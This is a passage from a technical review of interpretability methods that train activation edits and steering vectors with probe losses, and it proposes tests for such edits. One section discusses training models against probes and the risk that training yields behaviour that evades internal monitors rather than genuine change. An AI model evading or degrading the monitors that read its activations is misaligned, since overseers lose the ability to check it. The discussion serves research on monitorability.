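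A fairer test would train ReFT-r1 without its penalty. Wu and colleagues considered penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.005 but not zero. They also chose the training settings for all the single-direction methods by detection accuracy, so detection influenced the final ReFT-r1 vector in a way that doesn't appear in the loss. They suggest that learning detection and steering jointly "may be the key to advancement". Their results are compatible with that, but LoReFT steers better without any detection term. LoReFT also has more parameters, so its higher score doesn't show that a detection term is useless for a single direction.

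Steering also depended on the layer. ReFT-r1's steering score fell from 0.633 at the earlier layer to 0.509 at the later one in one model, and from 0.630 to 0.401 in the other. In the smaller model, its detection accuracy was higher at the later layer (0.965 against 0.952), so choosing the layer by detection alone would have led to worse steering. Probe accuracy could mislead in a similar way in the vision transformer that counted objects.

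### Choosing a direction by what it detects

Researchers can also use concept labels to choose among existing directions, without any gradient. A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of candidates. In AxBench, its features scored poorly on both tasks, averaging 0.695 for detection and 0.165 for steering. When Wu and colleagues used their labelled training texts to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection rose to 0.917, but steering stayed about the same, at 0.157.

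In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal of the verdict on sparse autoencoders. They used posts that users of eleven Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well a threshold on that share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. Then they steered Gemma-2-9B by fixing the chosen feature at a high value on every token.

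Jørgensen and Hansen tested the features from several forums at two layers, one of which had played no part in developing the method. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, had averaged about 0.59 on the 9B model in the original benchmark. The features steered about as well at both layers, though prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that the results hardly changed when they left out the filter for effects on the output, so that features chosen only for what they detected still steered well.

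The two studies selected features differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict AxBench. Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the combinations of tag and feature that matched best. Jørgensen and Hansen's tags were also simpler than the original concept descriptions. Prompting improved with these tags too, which suggests that some of the gain came from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench applied one steering strength to all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept.

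Neither result shows what a probe's gradient would do. Selection is limited to directions that the autoencoder learned in order to reconstruct natural activations. Directions along which activations hardly vary would do little for reconstruction, so the dictionary probably contains few of them. A probe's gradient is not limited in this way, as the unpenalised regression probes of Emneby and colleagues showed. Detection accuracy may therefore work better for choosing from a good set of directions than for adjusting a direction freely.

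### Matching natural activations

The closest published experiment to the missing comparison varies the weight of an auxiliary objective and keeps the other training settings fixed. The objective, called the counterfactual latent loss, uses a target activation instead of a classifier. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduced it as part of a method that learns how to exchange information between networks. Grant and colleagues later applied it to DAS so that edited activations would diverge less from natural ones.

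The loss needs a target for each edited activation. Suppose the algorithm has two variables, and the edit should leave the first at its base value $u$ and set the second to the source's value $v$. The experimenter collects natural inputs for which the algorithm's variables have exactly these values, and averages their activations at the site:

$$h_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h^{(x_i)}.$$

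The loss then compares the edited activation with this average:

$$L_{\text{CL}} = \frac12\lVert \tilde h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \frac12\,\frac{\tilde h^\top h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert\tilde h\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}}\rVert}.$$

The first term is half the squared L2 distance between the two vectors. The second is minus half their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. The complete objective is $L_{\text{out}} + \epsilon L_{\text{CL}}$. Only the rotation is trained, and it receives gradients from both losses. Concept labels are used to choose which activations to average.

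The weight $\epsilon$ needs care because the terms have very different scales. The cosine term can change by at most 1. The distance term has no upper limit. In an activation with 4,096 entries, a typical error of 0.2 per entry makes it about 82. With a weight of 1, matching the average could easily dominate the effect on the output.

Grant and colleagues added the loss to the Boundless DAS experiment with Alpaca, in which the model judges whether a price lies within a range. Prices vary continuously, so few inputs in the original data had exactly the required values, and they generated a suitable prompt for every training pair. They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the edited activations would have to move for their distribution to match the natural one.

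At small values of $\epsilon$, divergence fell while interchange intervention accuracy stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly. So an auxiliary loss on activations can change which intervention DAS finds without weakening its effect on the answer. Grant and colleagues claim this only for small $\epsilon$, which suggests that accuracy falls at larger values, as one would expect when the auxiliary loss starts to dominate.

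#### How this differs from satisfying a classifier

A classifier's score depends on one or a few combinations of the activation's coordinates, whereas the counterfactual latent loss compares every coordinate. In the earlier example with three coordinates, later layers use $u$ and $m$, the subject's number affects $u$ and $n$, and the probe relies almost entirely on $n$. The average singular activation is $(-1, -1, 0)$, and the target would be the average plural activation, $(1, 1, 0)$. The table shows how far each additive edit from that example remains from its three possible targets.

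| Edit | Remaining error in probe score | Remaining error in output | Squared distance to target activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on probe loss | 0 | 3.96 | 3.92 |
| Trained on output loss | 201 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Trained on both | 0 | 0 | 1.96 |

The edit in the last row satisfied the probe and produced the right output, although half of its effect came from $m$, which doesn't vary with number. This shows up in the distance to the target activation, which includes $m$ as well as $u$ and $n$. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the edit $(5, 1.6, 1.8)$ also produced the right output and satisfied a probe that read only the first entry, but its squared distance from the natural activation for that output, $(5, 0, 5)$, is 12.8.

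For an additive edit, the difference between the plural and singular averages minimizes the distance term alone, because adding it brings singular activations as close as possible to the plural average in squared distance. Training with this loss therefore moves a steering vector towards the difference of means, which was a better starting point than the probe's weights in the AxBench results. This solution also has the weaknesses of the difference of means, including the possibility that the vector steers in the opposite direction from the one intended.

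An interchange along one unit direction $d$ is a little more complicated. Write $t$ for the target activation. The edit replaces the base's coordinate along $d$ with the source's and leaves the rest alone, so

$$\lVert\tilde h - t\rVert^2 = \lVert h_b - t\rVert^2 - \big(d^\top(h_b - t)\big)^2 + \big(d^\top(h_s - t)\big)^2.$$

The distance falls if the source is closer to the target than the base is along $d$. In the three-coordinate example, $u$ and $n$ each improve the match by 4 on average, and $m$ doesn't improve it. The best direction is halfway between $u$ and $n$ and produces the full natural change. The matching loss gives $u$ and $n$ equal weight because the subject's number changes them equally, whereas a probe gives $n$ a hundred times the weight of $u$ because $n$ is less noisy.

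That result also shows the limit of matching, because the loss rewards a change in $n$ as much as a change in $u$, although no later layer uses $n$. Matching tests whether an activation resembles one from the right kind of input, rather than whether a classifier accepts it, but only the output loss can measure whether that resemblance affects the output. An average activation can also lack the property it should represent. In the earlier toy network, the midpoint of the two class A activations produced the answer B.

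#### Training without the output loss

Grant and colleagues trained an alignment using only a modified version of the loss. This version compares the edited activation with the target only inside the subspaces that the alignment assigns to the algorithm's variables. Because the alignment defines these subspaces, a stop-gradient on the target is needed so that training cannot lower the loss by changing the target.

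They tested the modified loss on artificial activations with two informative coordinates, one with two possible values and the other with five, that together defined ten classes. Another 16 coordinates held random noise. They trained a small network to identify the class, then learned an interchange for it with each loss. On classes left out of alignment training, accuracy was 0.997 with the output loss and 0.9988 with the matching loss. Divergence along the informative coordinates was 0.032 with the output loss and 0.007 with the matching loss.

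In another test, they trained the alignment on a group of closely spaced classes and applied it to a group of widely spaced ones, or the reverse. The matching loss generalised better than the output loss. Across 30 training runs, higher divergence during training correlated with lower accuracy on the other group and explained 73% of the variation in that accuracy. But the slope was shallow, so a difference in divergence as large as the one above corresponds to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

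These results don't establish that lower divergence caused the better generalisation. The 30 runs include three different losses, so any other difference between the losses would contribute to the same correlation. Grant and colleagues also selected the best alignment by accuracy when they trained on the output, but by divergence when they trained on the match.

More importantly for a probe, the artificial data had no equivalent of $n$. The two coordinates that varied with the class were the ones the network needed, and the other 16 were independent noise, so any method that found the informative coordinates would also find the ones in use. This isn't guaranteed in a language model. The experiment shows that a loss on activations can be enough when decodability and causal use coincide, but not what happens when they don't.

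### Matching the output distribution

A better-defined target can also come from the model's output. Geiger and colleagues defined DAS for any differentiable loss, so cross-entropy on the expected answer is only one option. Bao and colleagues proposed CDAS in 2026, which instead matches the whole next-word distribution after the edit to a counterfactual distribution, such as the one from the source run. CDAS trains only the subspace, using a gradient from the output, and uses concept labels only to choose the inputs.

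In the earlier example, cross-entropy favoured an edit that gave "are" a probability of 0.99 over one that reproduced the source run's 0.8. A common measure of the mismatch between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reverses that preference. It is zero when the edited run gives "are" and "is" the source run's 0.8 and 0.2, and for 0.99 and 0.01 it is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.99} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.01} \approx 0.43.$$

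A loss of this form penalises effects that are too large as well as effects that are too small. This fits Tanyel and Ayvaz's results, in which CDAS largely avoided the excess effects of ordinary DAS without a probe.

The distribution can't distinguish edits that produce the same output, though, such as the faithful and illusory ones in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. A second signal computed from the activation could still help there.

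Researchers can also get more constraints from the output by adding further swaps. *Model Alignment Search* trains on swaps within each network as well as between networks. It describes the within-network swaps as crucial because they encourage the rotation to separate the information behind the behaviour from everything else. Multi-task DAS similarly penalises changes to other attributes. An experiment that compares a probe loss only with plain DAS would not show whether extra output terms work better than the probe loss.

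### When the network's weights train too

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), an account of the theory behind DAS, treats probes and DAS as two supervised ways to find features in an activation. Both keep the network fixed. Researchers have also compared similar objectives for training the network itself, which leaves much more for the losses to change.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022) introduced interchange intervention training. This method assigns each variable of an algorithm to a site in a network, swaps activations there between inputs, and trains the network's weights until the swaps have the effect that the algorithm predicts. The paper compares it with multi-task training, in which an extra output head, much like a probe, learns to predict the variable's value from the same site. Multi-task training computes the head's loss directly from concept labels,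 whereas interchange intervention training uses the algorithm's variables only to determine the counterfactual answers the network should give after a swap.

The gradient from the additional head reaches only the layers up to the site, so it can train the site to represent the variable but can't train later layers to use that representation. Those later layers learn from the ordinary task loss, which depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on how the network computes it. The interchange loss trains the layers on both sides of the site, because the answer after a swap depends on how the early layers encode the variable and how the later ones use it. The interchange method gave the best results in all of the paper's experiments and produced networks that followed the intended algorithm more closely.

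This favours an interchange loss over a decodability loss for giving a variable a causal role. It doesn't show that the combination is worse than the interchange loss alone. The result also transfers only partly to a learned intervention, since a frozen network's later layers can't learn to use anything new. If a probe loss pushes the edit towards a feature that those layers don't use, further training won't make them use it.

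#### What happened to the probes

A probe may stop working after a model is trained against it. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (October 2025), Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, on toxic online comments. They fitted logistic probes to its layer 20 activations, using 500 of its responses per probe. A separate text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not.

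They then trained the model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they added the probe's prediction to the usual language-modelling loss:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h).$$

Here $h$ is the average activation in a training batch, and the gradient passes through the frozen probe into the model's trainable weights. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For DPO, the probe scored five candidate responses, and the lowest and highest scores determined which response to prefer and which to reject. DPO used the probe only to select training data, so no gradient passed through the probe to the model.

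In the table of results, the three columns on the right show how well different probes could still detect toxicity in the trained model. Held-out probes were not used in training, and retrained probes were fitted from scratch to the trained model's activations.

| Training | Toxic outputs | Training probes (AUC) | Held-out probes (AUC) | Retrained probes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
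| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

In the fine-tuning runs, where the probe's gradient was active, training against one probe lowered that probe's accuracy by 0.032 compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Held-out probes lost 0.010. New probes reached 0.973, slightly better than the 0.958 after ordinary fine-tuning, so a linear classifier could still find the information about toxicity.

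Part of the explanation may be that AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the probe's scores overall but still left toxic examples above non-toxic ones. If so, a new threshold alone would restore much of the accuracy. The loss permits this because it penalises a batch average and all the training comments were toxic, so a uniform shift of the activations reduces the loss without changing how the model distinguishes toxic text from other text.

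The penalty also has almost no gradient when the probe is confident that the text is toxic, which is where one might expect the gradient to be strongest. The gradient with respect to the activation is $p(1-p)w$, and at $p = 0.99$ the factor $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0099. With the cross-entropy loss $-\log(1-p)$, the factor would be 0.99.

The probe loss probably had little effect on behaviour. The drop from 38% to 35% is three responses out of 100, which is smaller than the sampling error. When Wehner and Fritz averaged ten probes and raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000, the share of toxic outputs varied between 36% and 42% with no clear trend. High probe accuracy after such a weak intervention is less reassuring than it would be after a large change in behaviour.

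The DPO runs did change behaviour substantially, from a starting rate of 23%. Probes stayed accurate after training on responses ranked by a probe, but after training with the text classifier, even retrained probes fell to 0.770. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer responses with low probe scores encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses. However, each condition ran with only one random seed, and they describe the results as noisy. The runs also didn't use the probe's gradient, so they are evidence about using probes to label training data.

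Ten probes trained on different samples from the same data had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, so their weight vectors were typically about 76° apart. Each probe's gradient would therefore push an additive edit in a largely different direction. If every vector consists of a shared part and unrelated noise, one probe is about 60° from the shared direction, and the average of ten is about 29° from it. Averaging can make the training signal considerably more stable, but it can't remove a bias that all the probes share, such as a preference for $n$.

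### The debate over training on model internals

Researchers disagree about whether to train models on signals from their internals. In a 2025 essay, Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique", and *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* cites the essay when it describes the risk. A monitor is most useful when training has not rewarded the model for changing what the monitor measures. Work reviewed in the paper found that training can produce either real honesty or behaviour that evades the monitor, depending on the set-up, so a good reading after training doesn't show which of the two occurred.

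The argument for training on a signal from the activations is that it could reward honesty more directly than training on the model's answers. If evaluators can't tell from the answers whether the model is honest, training on those answers may reward convincing lies. Two papers from 2026 support this approach. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* relies on refitting the probes during training, and Fel and colleagues trust suitable new probes to check the result.

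Much of the disagreement is about what can still serve as an independent check after a probe has been used in training. Refitting the probe addresses the objection that the old one is out of date, but only partly addresses the objection that researchers now use the same kind of evidence for training and for checking. The toxicity results don't strongly support either side, because retrained probes did well after fine-tuning but the fine-tuning barely changed the behaviour. Toxicity is also easy to recognise in the text, while the strongest argument for using internals concerns behaviour that is not easy to recognise there.

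The most serious objection is weaker for an intervention on a frozen network, because an edit used only to explain the network can't damage a monitor that runs on the unedited network. The objection still applies in full to an edit that stays in place to control a deployed model, because any monitor at the same site or later in the network would read activations partly shaped by training against a probe.

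## Testing an intervention that was trained with a probe

A probe used to train an edit is not an independent test of that edit, so a good reading from the probe can't show that the edit worked.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) shows how misleading such a reading can be. The study trained a text encoder to hide attributes such as race from a classifier that trained alongside it. After 50 passes through the data, that classifier was right 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing, but a new classifier with the same architecture and training data was right 56.0% of the time. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern with a separate logistic regression probe. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives a theoretical reason. Under certain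 conditions, the training probe is equally accurate on a good encoder and a bad one, and the main task's objective favours the bad one. Training also optimises the probe's reading when it produces an edit to a frozen network, although such an edit writes a concept, whereas these networks were learning to hide one.

A better test uses evidence that had no part in training. The seven steps below run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding.

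### New inputs, new probes and other concepts

The first step is to divide the data before training. Dalton compared three random seeds on a tuning set, fixed the intervention, and then ran it on the held-out problems. The tuning set has to be separate because choosing the best seed, layer or $\lambda$ also fits the intervention to the data. Where possible, the test set should contain new concept values as well as new sentences. An edit for birth year could be trained on some decades and tested on others. Grammatical number has only two values, so the experimenter can hold out words instead, for example by training on regular plurals with "is" and "are" and testing on "mice" with "has" and "have". This step rules out an edit that works only for the words or values it was trained on.

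Next, the experimenter applies fresh probes to the edited activation. They should differ from the training probe in their data, random seed and type, and include a linear probe, one with a hidden layer, and perhaps a difference of class averages. This rules out an edit that exploits one probe's quirks. Probes fitted to different samples can point in largely different directions, as in the toxicity experiments, so an edit along one probe's weights may change another's score much less. Each fresh probe should give the edited activation the same score as the source activation, since a higher score means that the edit has overshot.

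A low reading can also result from an inaccurate fresh probe. On some tasks with Pythia-70M, Khorasani and colleagues found that the accuracy of the probe used for editing fell to about 70%, which made the edits unstable, so each probe's accuracy on natural activations should be reported with its reading. Canby and colleagues add that their validation probes were never trained on edited activations and may be inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. They think this helps explain why edits that remove a concept score so badly.

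The third step is to check for damage to unrelated concepts, using both fresh probes (the selectivity score described earlier) and the network's answers to questions about other attributes. These concepts are best listed before training, starting with those that correlate with the target, such as the number of a nearby noun. Small changes are easy to miss because the probes make errors. In BERT's last layer, Canby and colleagues' validation probe was right 99.4% of the time for the subject but 88.4% for the nearby noun. This step cannot rule out side effects on concepts that were not listed.

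### Comparing the effect with whole-state patching

None of these readings shows that the network itself produces the edit's effect at that site. For the fourth step, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a three-part check of any learned effect $e$:

1. Measure $G^*$, the effect of whole-state patching at the site in its best context. Use the training pairs to find out whether the site has more effect when patched alone or when added to a patch of another region in that layer, and measure it in that setting.
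2. Report the ratio $e/G^*$. If its confidence interval lies above 1, attribute the excess $e - G^*$ to the direction that the training objective chose.
3. If $e$ is clearly above zero but $G^*$ is not, don't treat $e$ as evidence that the network uses the site.

In every case, they also repeat the edit with attention weights fixed at their values from the base run. The table shows the results of the check for ordinary DAS in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first two rows use the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the third uses "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". Effects are multiples of $T$, the effect of replacing the whole input, and brackets give 95% intervals.

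| Site | $G^*$ | $e$ | $e$ with attention held | $e/G^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 [0.51, 0.57] | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.97 [0.90, 1.04] |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.102 [0.093, 0.110] | 0.86 | 0.09 | 8.5 [7.8, 9.3] |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0, at most 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.43 | – |

At "cherished", the verb with the attention-driven effect described earlier, the ratio is far above 1 and the excess is 0.76. "Sweet" shows no sign of an excess. The third part of the check applies at "very", where the learned direction moves the answer by about half of $T$ even though copying the whole activation has no detectable effect.

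The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. A control task with arbitrary labels can't replace the check, because it corrects the score for a whole task, not for a particular site. Because the check measures only the size of an effect, it would miss the illusory direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network.

### Shuffled labels and natural activations

In the fifth step, the experimenter shuffles the concept labels, fits a new probe to them, and trains the intervention again with everything else unchanged. If the new intervention does as well as the original, the original's benefit did not come from the probe's information about the concept.

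Beating the shuffled version doesn't show that a direction affects behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions linked to capitulation, a model's tendency to give up its answer. In Qwen-1.5B, a direction with a quality score of 0.632 clearly beat a null distribution built from permuted labels, yet removing it had no effect on behaviour. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 also had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. The paper doesn't propose a general score threshold from three models.

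Directions of equal length provide a harder comparison. Shih, Winnicki and Darve used them in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* to test function vectors, a kind of steering vector. They built each vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translation into Spanish. They then added the vector at one layer to prompts whose examples had mismatched answers. On their scale, 1 is the gain from patching in the correct prompt's activation at that layer and every later one.

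In Llama, the translation vector scored 0.82, and four other directions of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the vector for changing verbs to the past tense scored 0.54 and a random direction scored 0.18, but three other comparison directions, including another task's vector, scored between 0.61 and 0.67. The effect in Qwen therefore wasn't specific to the chosen vector.

The sixth step measures how far the edit moves the activation from natural ones. Shih and colleagues found that their vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the activations for the mismatched and correct prompts. When they shortened the vectors to that natural length, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.017. Copying in the correct prompt's activation at the single layer did no better (0.014 and −0.015). The full-length vectors therefore controlled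 the answer without recreating the model's normal state at that layer. Shih and colleagues had picked settings where steering worked well, so these results don't show how often this happens.

Length alone can miss an unnatural edit, because activations barely vary along some directions. It helps to divide the movement along each principal direction $v_i$ by the natural standard deviation $\sigma_i$ along it:

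$$D(\tilde h) = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{v_i^\top(\tilde h - \mu_c)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average natural activation with the target value $c$, and the $v_i$ and $\sigma_i$ describe the natural activations around that average. If the standard deviation along one direction is 0.001, a movement of 0.1 hardly changes the edit's length but adds 100 standard deviations. The value of $D$ for held-out natural activations shows what is normal. A large $D$ is a reason to look more closely, not a proof of failure, since Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from ones that activate hidden pathways.

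### A behaviour that training did not use

The last step is to test the edit on a behaviour that depends on the same concept but was not used in training. For example, an edit trained on "is" and "are" could be tested on the choice between "themselves" and a singular pronoun.

Shih and colleagues ran a clear version of this test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at the current state's token to hold the opposite bit and left the written text unchanged. If later layers use the edited bit, the model should apply the next move to the edited state.

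It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for equally sized edits in random subspaces. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the prediction changed to match. In another control, they copied the activation from a real sequence that had continued differently. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases and the copied sequence's continuation in the rest. An edit that pushed a fixed answer would fail both controls.

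A probe at the edited token could not have predicted this result. The hidden bit was perfectly decodable there in both the original model and a version trained only on final answers, because the bit is written in the token. But the same edit left next-state predictions at chance in both models.

The function vectors did worse on a related test, in which Shih and colleagues changed which label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them, so part of the effect was tied to particular words.

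### An experiment that isolates the probe's gradient

These steps test a finished intervention. To learn whether the probe's gradient improved it, an experimenter would have to vary that gradient and keep the rest fixed: the network, the site, the counterfactual pairs, the kind of edit and the starting points. The comparison needs at least these versions:

| Version | What it isolates |
|---|---|
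| $\lambda = 0$ | Output loss alone |
| Frozen probe, several positive $\lambda$ | The effect of the probe's gradient |
| Jointly trained probe | Whether updating the probe helps |
| Probe with its gradient stopped | Coding errors and selection by probe reading |
| Probe trained on random labels | The effect of adding any second loss |
| Loss that matches natural activations | Whether a classifier is needed at all |

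The gradient-stopped version should reproduce the $\lambda = 0$ result exactly from the same starting point. If the experimenter then keeps the seed with the best probe reading, any difference comes from selecting that seed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* made an earlier comparison like the one between the frozen and jointly trained versions, but it used frozen and updated probes to train a model's weights.

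The probe loss can be a hundred times the output loss at the start of training, so it makes sense to set $\lambda$ by the relative size of the two gradients, trying ratios such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, and to scale the random-label probe in the same way. Ordinary cross-entropy would add its own excess effect to every version, so a second set of runs should use a squared error whose target is the site's whole-state effect. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, this loss kept learned effects close to that target. Repeating the comparison with fewer and more pairs would test the argument that a probe helps most when pairs are scarce.

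Using more seeds also makes it easier to distinguish a real difference between two versions from noise. If the mean difference equals its standard deviation across seeds, it is 1.7 standard errors from zero with three seeds and 3.2 with ten. Each seed should change both the probe's training sample and the edit's starting point.

The state-tracking models would make a good first test because Shih and colleagues have already found a subspace that holds the hidden bit, so one can measure how much of a learned edit lies in it. For their function vectors on this task, the share was only 6–13%, although the vectors often produced the intended next state. The two models that don't use the bit would serve as negative controls, since a probe can decode it perfectly from both.

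The probe loss probably improves explanation if its edits work better on untrained behaviours, change unrelated concepts less and match the effect of whole-state patching more closely than both edits trained with $\lambda = 0$ and edits trained with the random-label probe. In the state-tracking model, more of the edit should also lie within the known subspace. If the matching loss does equally well, the benefit comes from staying near natural activations, and the classifier is unnecessary.

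Other results would support using the probe loss only for control. The loss might make an edit succeed on more new prompts without side effects, but the edit's effect might also rise further above that of whole-state patching or depend on an unnaturally large change. Such an edit would be useful for steering a model but would provide little evidence about how the model works. If fresh probes gave better readings but the model's output stayed the same, the loss would have no clear value for either purpose.

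### Choosing among probes by intervening

As a compromise, the experimenter can fit a range of probes to activations alone, intervene along each probe's direction, and keep the probe whose interventions work best. This avoids using a probe's gradient to train the intervention. Emneby and colleagues chose their penalty this way and recommend doing so for regression probes in general. They chose Llama's layer similarly, using 200 pairs and a separately tuned probe at each layer.

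Criteria that take less compute are not adequate substitutes. *RAPTOR* also tries several penalties but selects by validation accuracy, which can favour a direction that the network does not use. Choosing the direction with the most variance also fails, because in Emneby and colleagues' experiments variance kept rising as the penalty increased past the point where interventions worked best.

Selection uses far less information about the later layers than gradient training does. A choice among twelve probes conveys at most $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits, so it can do little to construct an artificial direction. It also can't find a good direction if none of the candidates has one. In the three-coordinate example, a heavy enough penalty gives weights close to $(1, 1, 0)$, and an interchange along that direction produces nearly the full natural change. Selection would therefore work in that example,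 unless every candidate relied on $n$ alone.

Choosing among even a few candidates requires new data for the final test. If twelve candidates were equally good and their measured losses had independent errors, the winner would look about 1.6 standard errors better than it was. Emneby and colleagues reported intervention results on the same data they used to choose the penalty, so their figures for the selected probes may be slightly optimistic. As a next step, they suggest the same kind of sweep for logistic probes, which are more common.
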